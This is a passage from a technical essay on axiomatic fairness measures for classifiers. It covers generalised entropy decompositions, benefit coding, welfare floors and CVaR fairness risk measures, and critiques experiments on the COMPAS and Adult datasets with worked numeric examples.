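P and Q have no labels, so acceptance has to be the benefit. For two groups, the between-group part is then

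$$\frac{p_A\,p_B\,(\text{acceptance gap})^2}{2a^2},$$

where a is the overall acceptance rate. This is 0.125 for P and 0 for Q, so the index ranks them correctly.

Total inequality is 0.5 for both P and Q. With yes-or-no benefits, the total is (1 − a)/(2a), so it depends only on a, the share of people the classifier accepts. Replacing P with Q moves 0.125 of inequality from between the groups to within them, a change that the total alone doesn't show.

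The between-group part is 25% of the total for P, and 12.5% for the first classifier in the ten-person example. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank book, warns against concluding from low percentages like these that group differences are unimportant, because society may care much more about inequality between groups than about the same amount within them. The percentage also depends on how finely we divide the population. Speicher and colleagues prove that crossing one division with another, such as sex with race, never lowers the between-group part, and that this part equals the total if every person is their own group.

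Elbers, Lanjouw and colleagues, in *Re-Interpreting Sub-Group Inequality Decompositions*, propose comparing the between-group part with its largest possible value given the same number and relative sizes of groups. If we rearrange the first classifier's ten benefits to make the group means as different as possible, the between-group part is 0.15. The actual between-group part, 0.025, is one-sixth of that maximum and one-eighth of total inequality.

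### The penalty-derived measures against the axioms

Some of these axioms are poorly suited to measures of group differences. If one accepted member of A in P swaps outcomes with a rejected member of B, both groups have an acceptance rate of 1/2. The list of individual benefits is unchanged, so anonymity requires the value to stay the same, but any measure of inequality between the groups should fall. Such a measure can be anonymous only in the weaker sense that its value doesn't change when the groups swap names. Decomposability is also unsuitable because it requires a within-group part, which these measures are designed to exclude.

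The transfer principle needs restating too, because a transfer between two members of the same group doesn't affect a comparison of group averages, and nobody can transfer part of a yes-or-no decision. A version for groups requires the measure to fall when acceptances move from the group with the higher acceptance rate to the group with the lower one, without reversing the order of the rates. The table uses this version in every row but the first. Acceptance is the benefit throughout, and the gap and covariance are absolute values.

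| Measure | Anonymity | Population invariance | Transfer | Zero-normalisation | Scale invariance | Decomposability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised entropy, total | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generalised entropy, between groups | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Acceptance gap | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mutual information of decisions | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
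| Covariance | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Sigmoid gap | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Wasserstein distance | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Squared MMD, bandwidth 2 | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The measures in the last four rows fail zero-normalisation because they use scores. If we add 2 to every score in Q, the classifier accepts everyone, so all eight people have the same benefit. But the covariance is still 0.5, the sigmoid gap is 0.023, the Wasserstein distance is 2 and the squared MMD is 0.43.

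Going from P to Q moves one acceptance from group A to group B and makes the acceptance rates equal, so a measure that passes the transfer test should decrease. Instead, the covariance rises from 0 to 0.5, the sigmoid gap from 0.120 to 0.131 and the squared MMD from 0.21 to 0.43, while the Wasserstein distance stays at 2, so all four fail the test.

Both failures occur because the measures are not functions of the benefits, since two classifiers that make identical decisions can have different values of the same measure. If the prediction sets a salary, the score is the benefit, and the covariance then passes both tests, with the groups' mean salaries in place of their acceptance rates.

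Scale invariance fails even for measures computed from decisions. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and one classifier accepts 10% of A and 5% of B, while another accepts 20% of A and 10% of B. From the first classifier to the second, the benefit rates and the acceptance gap both double, and mutual information rises from 0.0046 to 0.0100 nats. Among the score-based measures, the covariance, the sigmoid gap and the Wasserstein distance double, and the squared MMD quadruples, if accepted people all score 1 and rejected people all score 0. The between-group part of generalised entropy stays at 0.056.

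Population invariance is the only property that almost all the measures share, because they are built from averages. An exception is the version of MMD that leaves out self-pairs to correct its bias. For a batch with scores of 1 and −1 in each group, its value changes from −0.86 to −0.29 when everyone is copied once.

### Relative and absolute inequality

Failing scale invariance may not be a fault. For two groups of equal size, a scale-invariant measure of acceptance rates depends only on their ratio, r. At α = 2 the between-group part is

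$$\frac12\left(\frac{1-r}{1+r}\right)^2.$$

An advantage of the index is that the four-fifths rule corresponds to a single limit on it, about 0.0062, which is not true of mutual information. A disadvantage is that a classifier that accepts nobody in B scores 0.5 whether it accepts 1% of A or all of A. If it accepts nobody at all, the mean benefit is zero and the index is undefined.

In *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures*, Tsang and Shehadeh (2022) replace scale invariance with translation invariance (adding the same amount to everyone's outcome leaves the measure unchanged) and positive homogeneity (doubling every outcome doubles the measure). They also require continuity, symmetry, convexity and a value of zero exactly when all outcomes are equal. They show that, with two groups, every measure that meets these requirements is a constant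 multiple of the absolute difference between the groups' outcomes.

The acceptance gap therefore has its own axiomatic justification. A developer has to choose between the two sets of axioms, because a continuous, zero-normalised measure that is both scale invariant and translation invariant would always be zero. With both invariances, we could repeatedly halve everyone's distance from the mean without changing the value. The benefits would approach perfect equality, where the value is zero, so the value must have been zero from the start. Tsang and Shehadeh write that there is no consensus on whether absolute or relative measures are better, and that the choice often depends on the context.

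### Counting a false positive as 0 or 1

Speicher and colleagues show how their index accounts for group size with an example in which the choice matters. Of the people who deserve rejection, 70% are in group A and 30% in group B. One classifier wrongly accepts 80% of those in A and 60% of those in B, and the other wrongly accepts 60% in A and 80% in B. The false positive rates of the two groups differ by 20 percentage points under both classifiers, but the between-group index is 0.06 for the first and 0.04 for the second, so the first is more unfair by that index.

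These values follow from counting a correct rejection as 1 and a false positive as 0. But for the person concerned, a false positive is usually a good outcome, such as getting a loan or being released. If we count a false positive as 1 and a correct rejection as 0, the ranking reverses.

| Benefit of a false positive | Benefit of a correct rejection | 80% in A, 60% in B | 60% in A, 80% in B |
|---|---|---|---|
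| 0 | 1 | 0.062 | 0.036 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.0014 | 0.0015 |

The reversal comes from dividing by the squared mean benefit. The numerator, $p_A\,p_B$ times the squared difference in rates, is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2² = 0.0084 in every cell. In the first row, the mean benefits are 0.26 and 0.34, so the first classifier has the smaller denominator and the higher index. In the second row, they are 0.74 and 0.66, so the second classifier has the higher index.

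The third row uses the values from the formula for individual fairness. Speicher and colleagues therefore recommend one coding for comparing false positive rates and another for comparing individuals, and the two codings lead to different conclusions about which of these classifiers treats the groups more unequally. A translation-invariant measure such as the absolute gap does not depend on the coding. It has the same value in every cell, so the two classifiers tie.

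### Choosing the benefit values

Speicher and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit values are a choice. They write that a fairness condition fixes only which outcomes are better than others, and that the numbers depend on the task and may be hard to determine. A defendant prefers release, while society may prefer an accurate decision and may care more about one kind of error than the other. A later paper that shares two authors with theirs, *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues, 2018), gives a false positive a benefit of 1.5 instead of 2.

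People can disagree about how to order the outcomes. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, Liang and Lu (2024) imagine two equally large groups of patients. Most people in the first group need a treatment and most in the second do not, and an algorithm can see only which group a patient belongs to. Suppose the shares who need it are 80% and 20%, and the algorithm treats everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. If the benefit is being treated, the between-group index is 0.5, the highest possible for two groups of equal size. If the benefit is a correct decision, each group has a mean of 0.8 and the index is 0. If the benefit is defined as $b_i = \hat y_i - y_i + 1$, the index is 0.02.

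This algorithm is the best available for a designer who values correct decisions and dislikes inequality between the groups, but it violates demographic parity, equal opportunity and equality of false positive rates. Treating everybody would satisfy all three conditions, but the decisions would be right for 80% of one group and only 20% of the other. Liang and Lu conclude that these conditions need a justification other than welfare, though they do not conclude that the conditions are wrong.

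The choice of zero point for the benefit can change which classifier scores as more unequal, even when the order and spacing of the outcomes are fixed. Jin and colleagues generalise the benefit to $a(\hat y_i - y_i) + c$, where c is the benefit of a correct decision and a is the amount that an error adds or takes away. Suppose one classifier wrongly rejects two people in ten and another wrongly accepts three in ten. With a = 1 and c = 1, they score 0.125 and 0.062. Raising c to 5 adds 4 to everyone's benefit, and the scores become 0.0035 and 0.0037, which reverses the order.

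Incomes have a natural zero, but it is unclear what zero benefit from a decision would be. Jin and colleagues instead note that a larger ratio of c to a makes the index on a sample a more reliable estimate of the index in the population. If the ratio is too large, however, the values become so small that unfairness is hard to detect.

### Dependence on correct labels

Four of the five benefit functions in the first table depend on who deserves acceptance. Speicher and colleagues assume that the training labels record this correctly.

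If the labels are biased, the index can rate a classifier that reproduces the bias as fairer than one that doesn't. Suppose half of each group deserves acceptance, but only a quarter of B is recorded as deserving because of past discrimination. A classifier that copies the records gives everyone a benefit of 1 and has an index of zero. One that accepts exactly the people who deserve it has an index of 0.043, because it accepts a quarter of B that is recorded as undeserving.

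Žliobaitė had warned of this weakness in balanced residuals, an earlier measure that compares the groups' average difference between label and prediction. That measure is zero when a model perfectly predicts discriminatory data, but it may indicate discrimination when the model gives everyone the same prediction. The between-group part under $b_i = \hat y_i - y_i + 1$ is zero in the same cases as balanced residuals, so the warning applies to it too. With acceptance as the benefit, the index doesn't need labels. In the example above, it would be 0.056 for the classifier that copies the records and 0 for the accurate one. But it also counts a difference in acceptance rates as unfairness when the groups really differ in how many people deserve acceptance.

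### Whether group size should count

Earlier measures of group fairness usually compared rates without regard to group size. Speicher and colleagues object that researchers never explained this choice, although group sizes affect accuracy. The 70%/30% example does not show whether a measure should depend on group size, because the factor $p_A\,p_B$ is the same for both classifiers and their ranking depends on how benefits are coded.

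There is a better argument for weighting in Liang and Lu's measure of unfairness. Someone who must choose an algorithm before knowing which group they will belong to is more likely to end up in a larger group. If φ is a concave function that describes this person's dislike of risk, and $U_g$ is the expected utility in group g, the measure is

$$h=\phi\Big(\sum_g p_g U_g\Big)-\sum_g p_g\,\phi(U_g).$$

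The quantity h is the loss in value from facing a random group instead of receiving the average for certain. If φ is the logarithm, h equals the between-group part of generalised entropy in the limiting case α = 0. With acceptance as the utility, it is 0.144 for P and 0 for Q.

The argument against weighting groups by size is that it makes harm to small groups hard to see. If a classifier rejects everyone in a 1% minority and accepts half of everyone else, the between-group index at α = 2 is 0.005. If the excluded group were half the population, the index would be 0.5. After talking to legal experts, Žliobaitė recommended reporting the largest difference between groups, and mentioned a sum weighted by group size only as an alternative.

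The largest difference between group rates ignores every group between the highest and the lowest. Acceptance rates of 20%, 50% and 80% give the same value as 20%, 20% and 80%. Sheng, Zhang and Diao (2025), in *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective*, instead apply inequality measures to the full list of group rates. The Gini index is 0.27 for the first list above and 0.33 for the second. Each group has one entry in the list, so a 1% minority counts as much as any other group. The Gini index is also scale invariant.

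If the Gini index is calculated with one entry per group, its value depends on how we draw the groups. If two groups have acceptance rates of 20% and 80%, the index is 0.30. Splitting the first group into two halves that each have a rate of 20% raises it to 0.33, although nobody's treatment has changed. An index that weights each group by its size stays the same after such a split. A developer who wants to protect small minorities could report each group's rate alongside the weighted index, because a single number can hide them.

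### Equality at a lower level

Zero-normalisation gives any equal distribution a perfect score of 0, however low the benefits are. Heidari and colleagues compare a model that gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each with one that gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. Four of the five are better off under the second model, and the fifth loses only 0.02. Generalised entropy at α = 2 is 0 for the first model and 0.016 for the second, so the first counts as fairer by this measure.

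They propose measuring welfare instead, as the average of $b_i^{\alpha}$ with α between 0 and 1, where higher is better. With α = 0.5, the first model scores 0.894 and the second 0.996. The measure keeps anonymity, population invariance and the transfer principle, with welfare rising after a transfer to a worse-off person. It drops zero-normalisation and instead satisfies monotonicity, which requires that an option is better if it makes everyone better off. People whose benefits are the same under two options also do not affect the comparison between them.

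If two models have the same mean benefit, the welfare measure ranks them in the same order as the Atkinson index, a standard inequality measure, but the two measures can disagree if the means differ. The welfare measure has no value that corresponds to perfect fairness, so it can rank models but cannot show whether the best of them is fair. It also depends on the benefit values and labels.

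## Judging and training classifiers with axiomatic measures

Researchers have used axiomatic measures in two ways: to score classifiers trained with an ordinary group constraint, and as the target of training.

### A group constraint scored by generalised entropy

Speicher and colleagues used generalised entropy, the inequality index from the previous section, to see how a group constraint affects individuals. They used the records of 5,786 COMPAS defendants and treated a prediction of no new crime within two years as acceptance. They trained logistic regressions under Zafar's limit on the covariance between race and wrongful rejection. The limit began at the covariance of an unconstrained model and fell to zero in steps of 5% of that value. They averaged the results over ten random splits of the data, with 70% for training and 30% for testing.

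As the limit tightened, inequality between white and non-white defendants fell, but inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily. Total inequality rose as the limit went from 80% to 60% of its starting value, and at some settings it was higher than with no constraint.

The effects were small. In the graphs, the total ranges from about 0.160 to 0.175, so it varied by no more than about a tenth. The between-group part ranges from 0 to about 0.004, at most about 2.5% of the total, and each racial group's within-group part ranges from about 0.06 to 0.10. In another test on the same data, an ordinary logistic regression had a total of 0.145, so the totals of the two tests' unconstrained models differed by at least as much as the constraint changed the total.

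It also helps to know what the total responds to. Let u be the share of all people whom the classifier wrongly accepts and v the share whom it wrongly rejects. With the benefit $b_i = \hat y_i - y_i + 1$ and α = 2, the index is

$$E_2 = \frac{u + v - (u-v)^2}{2\,(1+u-v)^2}.$$

If the two kinds of error are equally common, the total index is half the error rate. A loss of three percentage points in accuracy would then raise the index by 0.015, which is the full range on the graph. A small change in the mix of errors could shift it by about as much. With a 34% error rate split evenly, the index is 0.170, but with 19% wrongful acceptances and 15% wrongful rejections it is 0.156. The graphs do not show accuracy, so the index may have risen simply because the constrained models made more mistakes.

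### Accepting everyone

The formula also gives wrongful acceptances less weight than wrongful rejections. The table compares three classifiers that Speicher and colleagues trained on COMPAS with two trivial classifiers. The values for the trivial classifiers follow from the formula and the fact that 55% of defendants did not reoffend.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 66% | 0.145 |
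| Support vector machine | 67% | 0.151 |
| Random forest | 65% | 0.134 |
| Accept everyone | 55% | 0.059 |
| Reject everyone | 45% | 0.611 |

Accepting everyone has by far the lowest index, although 45% of the decisions are wrong. Speicher and colleagues observed the same pattern when they varied the threshold of the three trained classifiers. As each classifier rejected more people, its index kept rising, while its accuracy first rose and then fell. Speicher and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, some classifier has an index of zero exactly when some classifier makes no errors. But when perfect prediction is impossible, the classifier with the lowest index can be much less accurate than the best one available.

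### Proposition 3.3

Speicher and colleagues link the COMPAS result to their Proposition 3.3. Among all classifiers that reach a required accuracy, let T be the one with the lowest total inequality and G one with the lowest between-group inequality. If several tie for the lowest total, T is the one among them with the least between-group inequality. According to the proposition, if T and G differ in between-group inequality, G has both more within-group inequality and more total inequality.

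By definition, G has less between-group inequality than T, and its total inequality cannot be lower than T's. If the totals were equal, the tie-break would have selected G, so G's total must be higher. Since its between-group part is smaller, its within-group part must be larger.

This argument assumes that the index is the sum of the two parts, that both searches cover the same classifiers with the same accuracy requirement, and that both find the true optimum. It uses no other property of inequality, so it holds for any sum of two quantities. It also shows, conversely, that whenever T and G differ, minimising the total leaves more between-group inequality than necessary.

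The proposition compares G with T, which nobody trained in the COMPAS experiment, so it doesn't imply that a group constraint makes an ordinary classifier worse. The experiment compared constrained classifiers with an unconstrained one and set no accuracy requirement. Also, Zafar's constraint targets wrongful rejections, while the between-group part compares mean benefits, in which wrongful acceptances can offset wrongful rejections.

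### The dispute over the between-group share

Speicher and colleagues conclude that existing methods may target only a small fraction of a classifier's unfairness. They argue that these methods help reduce total unfairness only when the between-group part is large. When they varied the threshold of a logistic regression on COMPAS, the total reached almost 0.6, but the between-group part never exceeded about 0.01. The between-group share grew as they divided people into more groups, but it was still only about a tenth with 18 groups defined by sex, race and age.

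A small between-group share can still accompany a large gap between groups. For two groups of equal size and an overall mean benefit of 1, a between-group part of 0.004 corresponds to a difference of 0.18 in mean benefit. For example, one group's acceptance rate could match its share of deserving people while the other's fell 18 percentage points short. Few people would call that gap negligible, yet the between-group part would be only about 2.5% of the total here. Two group labels cannot account for most of the variation in thousands of individual outcomes, so we should expect a low percentage even from a seriously biased classifier.

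There are also legal and historical reasons to give group differences separate weight. The four-fifths rule compares acceptance rates between groups and does not measure inequality within a group. A group that lenders, employers and courts all treat worse also suffers a cumulative disadvantage, which an index of one classifier's decisions cannot measure. Speicher and colleagues accept that a focus on groups may be justified for legal reasons or "to redress particular social prejudices".

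In their data, the random forest was about as accurate as the other two classifiers and had similar total unfairness, but its between-group share was much smaller for several ways of dividing people, including by sex. The totals alone don't show this difference.

The rise in inequality among white defendants is the strongest support for the view that group penalties target the wrong quantity. If the constraint narrowed the racial gap by wrongly rejecting more white defendants, that would be levelling down, and the gap alone would not show it. But each group's error rates would show it more directly than the index does. The experiment is therefore a good reason to report more than the gap, but only weak evidence against group penalties.

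### Training on generalised entropy

Jin and colleagues use the index as a constraint. They look for the classifier with the fewest errors among those whose generalised entropy of benefits is at most γ, where person $i$'s benefit is $a(\hat y_i - y_i) + c$. The principle is that errors should not leave some people much better off than others, whatever their group.

This problem isn't convex for a single classifier, so they allow a lottery that uses classifier h with probability $D_h$:

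$$\min_D \sum_h D_h\,\text{error}(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_h D_h\, I_\alpha(h) \le \gamma.$$

Both sums are linear in the probabilities, so the problem is convex even though it uses actual decisions. However, the limit now applies only to the average. A lottery that picks a classifier at 0.05 or one at 0.15 with equal probability meets a limit of 0.10, but half the time it picks the one that exceeds the limit.

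Their algorithm finds the lottery in repeated rounds:

1. Draw the penalty weight λ at random as either zero or a fixed maximum.
2. Find the single classifier with the lowest value of error plus λ times the index.
3. Adjust the odds for the next draw, making the maximum more likely if the classifier exceeded γ and less likely if it did not.
4. After the last round, give every chosen classifier a probability equal to the share of rounds in which it was chosen.

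Jin and colleagues prove that the lottery's training error exceeds the best possible by at most 2ν, where ν is a chosen tolerance, and that its index exceeds γ by at most $(1+2\nu)/\lambda_{\max}$. With their settings of ν = 0.005 and a maximum weight $\lambda_{\max}$ of 20, the second bound allows the index to exceed γ by about 0.05. This is very loose, because with α = 2, a = 5 and c = 8, an unconstrained classifier that wrongly accepts 5% of people and wrongly rejects 10% has an index of 0.031. A larger maximum weight would tighten the bound, but the number of rounds required grows roughly with the square of that weight and already exceeds three billion at these settings.

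They also bound the difference between the index on a sample and its true value. For 10,000 people, 95% confidence and the same settings, the bound is 1.1, far above any value the index is likely to take. This bound has no term for the flexibility of the model, so it can hold only for a classifier chosen before seeing the data. A second bound includes such a term. Both bounds shrink to zero as the sample grows, which is their main theoretical value.

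In the experiments, step 2 searched over 201 thresholds on the scores of one logistic regression. Because λ takes only two values, the search returns at most two thresholds (barring ties), and the final model chooses between them at random. Tightening γ lowered the index and raised the error on test data, as expected.

With α = 1, a tighter limit increased the between-group part on Adult, where the groups were men and women, and reduced it on COMPAS, where they were white and African-American defendants. The difference in wrongful rejection rates also moved in opposite directions on the two datasets. A shared threshold determines how many people the model accepts but cannot change how it ranks them, so there was little reason to expect a consistent effect on groups.

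### A floor under welfare

Heidari and colleagues replace the limit on inequality with a minimum level of welfare:

$$\min_h \text{loss}(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac1n\sum_i b_i^{\alpha} \ge \tau, \qquad 0<\alpha<1.$$

The principle is the veil of ignorance, philosopher John Rawls's idea of choosing without knowing which of the affected people one will be. Welfare here is the expected utility of someone choosing this way. Since α is below 1, an extra unit of benefit adds less utility for a person who already has a lot.

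The axioms from the previous section almost determine this formula. If the measure is also continuous, and multiplying all benefits by the same number never changes which of two distributions is better, then by a theorem from economics the only options are sums of $b^\alpha$, of $\ln b$, or of $-b^\alpha$ with negative α. In the limit as α goes to minus infinity, only the benefits of the worst-off people affect the measure.

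If the benefit is a linear function of the prediction, the constraint is convex, so a solver can find the exact optimum for linear regression. But the constraint does not guarantee low inequality, because a higher mean benefit can offset greater inequality. For example, with α = 0.5, a welfare floor of 1 allows two people to have benefits of 1 and 1, which give a welfare of 1, or benefits of 1 and 4, which give 1.5.

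The easiest way to raise welfare may be to raise every prediction. Heidari and colleagues prove that if a linear model fits the data perfectly, the best way to reach a welfare floor τ above 1 is to add $\tau^{1/\alpha}-1$ to everyone's prediction. With α = 0.5 and τ = 1.1, a model that predicts salaries would raise each prediction by 0.21 units, leaving the difference in mean predicted salary between the groups unchanged.

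The experiments show this effect. On Communities and Crime, where the model predicted a number, raising the floor at first reduced the difference in mean predictions between mostly white and mostly non-white communities. As the floor rose further, the model relied on a large constant and the difference grew again. On COMPAS, the difference in wrongful rejection rates between racial groups fell to zero because the model eventually accepted everyone who deserved it. Accuracy fell on both datasets, while inequality between individuals, measured by the Atkinson index, fell consistently.

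A classifier can avoid a penalty on the acceptance gap by rejecting everyone, whereas a welfare floor pushes it towards accepting everyone. This is better for the people being judged, but a court or bank also has to consider the harm that wrongful acceptances do to others. In this method, only the prediction loss accounts for that harm.

### Fairness risk measures

Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, start from the average prediction loss in each group. Ordinary training minimises the mean of these losses, and they add a term for how much the losses differ:

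$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}[L(f)] + D(L(f)),$$

where L(f) is the list of group losses, each weighted by the group's share, and D is zero when they are all equal. They require the whole objective to satisfy seven axioms. The most important are convexity, monotonicity (the objective never rises when some groups' losses fall and no group's loss rises) and aversity (it is above the mean whenever the losses differ). The others concern scaling, adding a constant to every loss, continuity and not depending on which group has which loss.

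They argue that without convexity, a developer could make the measure smaller just by splitting people into subgroups. Tsang and Shehadeh repeat this argument for their own class of measures. Together with monotonicity, convexity also makes the training problem convex whenever the prediction loss and the set of models are convex.

Monotonicity prevents the objective from rewarding levelling down. Take two groups of equal size and the objective

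$$\text{mean loss} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,|L_A - L_B|,$$

which adds λ times the standard deviation of the two losses. With λ = 2 and a loss of 0.2 in each group, the value is 0.2. If the loss in A falls to 0.1, the value rises to 0.25, although nobody is worse off. This happens for any λ above 1. Williamson and Menon exclude the standard deviation from their class on the ground that it is not convex, but it is convex, and the axiom it can violate is monotonicity.

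Their main example is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, a measure from finance. It is the average loss over the worst-off share 1 − α of the groups. With ten groups of equal size and α = 0.8, it is the average of the two highest losses. At α = 0 it is the ordinary mean, and as α approaches 1 it becomes the loss of the worst-off group. To compute it during training, they use

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \min_{\rho}\left\{\rho + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,L-\rho)\big]\right\},$$

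in which only groups with losses above ρ contribute to the expectation.

For two equal groups, CVaR is the same as the objective above with λ = α/(1 − α), capped at 1. The cap prevents training from lowering the objective by harming the better-off group. The corresponding measure of unfairness is CVaR minus the mean loss, which is 0.1 when the groups' losses are 0.3 and 0.1 and α is at least 0.5.

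The theory guarantees a convex problem with the stated properties, but not equal losses or equal acceptance rates. Later work extends the approach. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) derives bounds on a family of group risk measures, including CVaR, for new data, and *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) covers problems with more than two classes and groups.

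Williamson and Menon tested CVaR on synthetic data and on the Adult dataset, with men and women as the groups and 100 random splits. Higher values of α reduced both accuracy and the equal opportunity gap. They describe the trade-off as reasonable compared with an ordinary support vector machine and the method of Donini and colleagues. They tried nine values of α from 0.1 to 0.9, but with two equally weighted groups, the five values from 0.5 upwards define the same objective.

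The framework allows continuous attributes such as income. But if everyone in the dataset has a different income, each person is a separate group, and CVaR becomes the average of the largest individual losses. Income then plays no part in the measure unless the developer groups or smooths its values.

### What smoothing costs

Heidari and colleagues' regression method trains directly on the measure they justified, because a predicted salary can itself be a person's benefit. Their classification method cannot, because the yes-or-no decision makes the constraint non-convex. They replace the decision with the score divided by 5 and require the model's weight vector to have length 1. The length requirement prevents training from raising the measured benefit by enlarging the scores without changing any decision. But weight vectors of a fixed length do not form a convex set, so the classification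 problem is still not convex.

The axioms now apply to the smoothed benefits instead of the outcomes people receive. Suppose everyone in P and Q deserves acceptance. Heidari and colleagues' formula then gives an actual benefit of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and a smoothed benefit of 0.5 plus a tenth of the score.

| Measure | P, decisions | Q, decisions | P, smoothed | Q, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
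| Between-group index, α = 2 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0.014 |
| Total index, α = 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.060 | 0.083 |
| Welfare, α = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.695 | 0.760 |

Smoothing reverses the order of P and Q on the between-group index, as the covariance did. It also breaks the ties on the other two measures, although both classifiers accept half of the people overall. A steeper curve would bring the smoothed values closer to the actual ones but restore the weak gradients described earlier.

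Jin and colleagues avoid smoothing, but their method needs a routine that finds the best single classifier for each penalty weight. Finding that classifier is easy when choosing among 201 thresholds but hard when training a neural network.

Williamson and Menon's objective remains convex because it uses a convex prediction loss in place of the error rate. Their experiments used the squared hinge, $\max(0, 1 - y f(x))^2$, with y = 1 for deserving people and −1 for others. If everyone in P deserves acceptance, the one rejected member of A, with a score of −3, has a loss of 16, and each of the three rejected members of B has a loss of 4. The average loss is 4 in A and 3 in B, so A counts as the worse-off group, although the classifier rejects three times as many people in B. With α at 0.5 or above, training would first target the loss in A.
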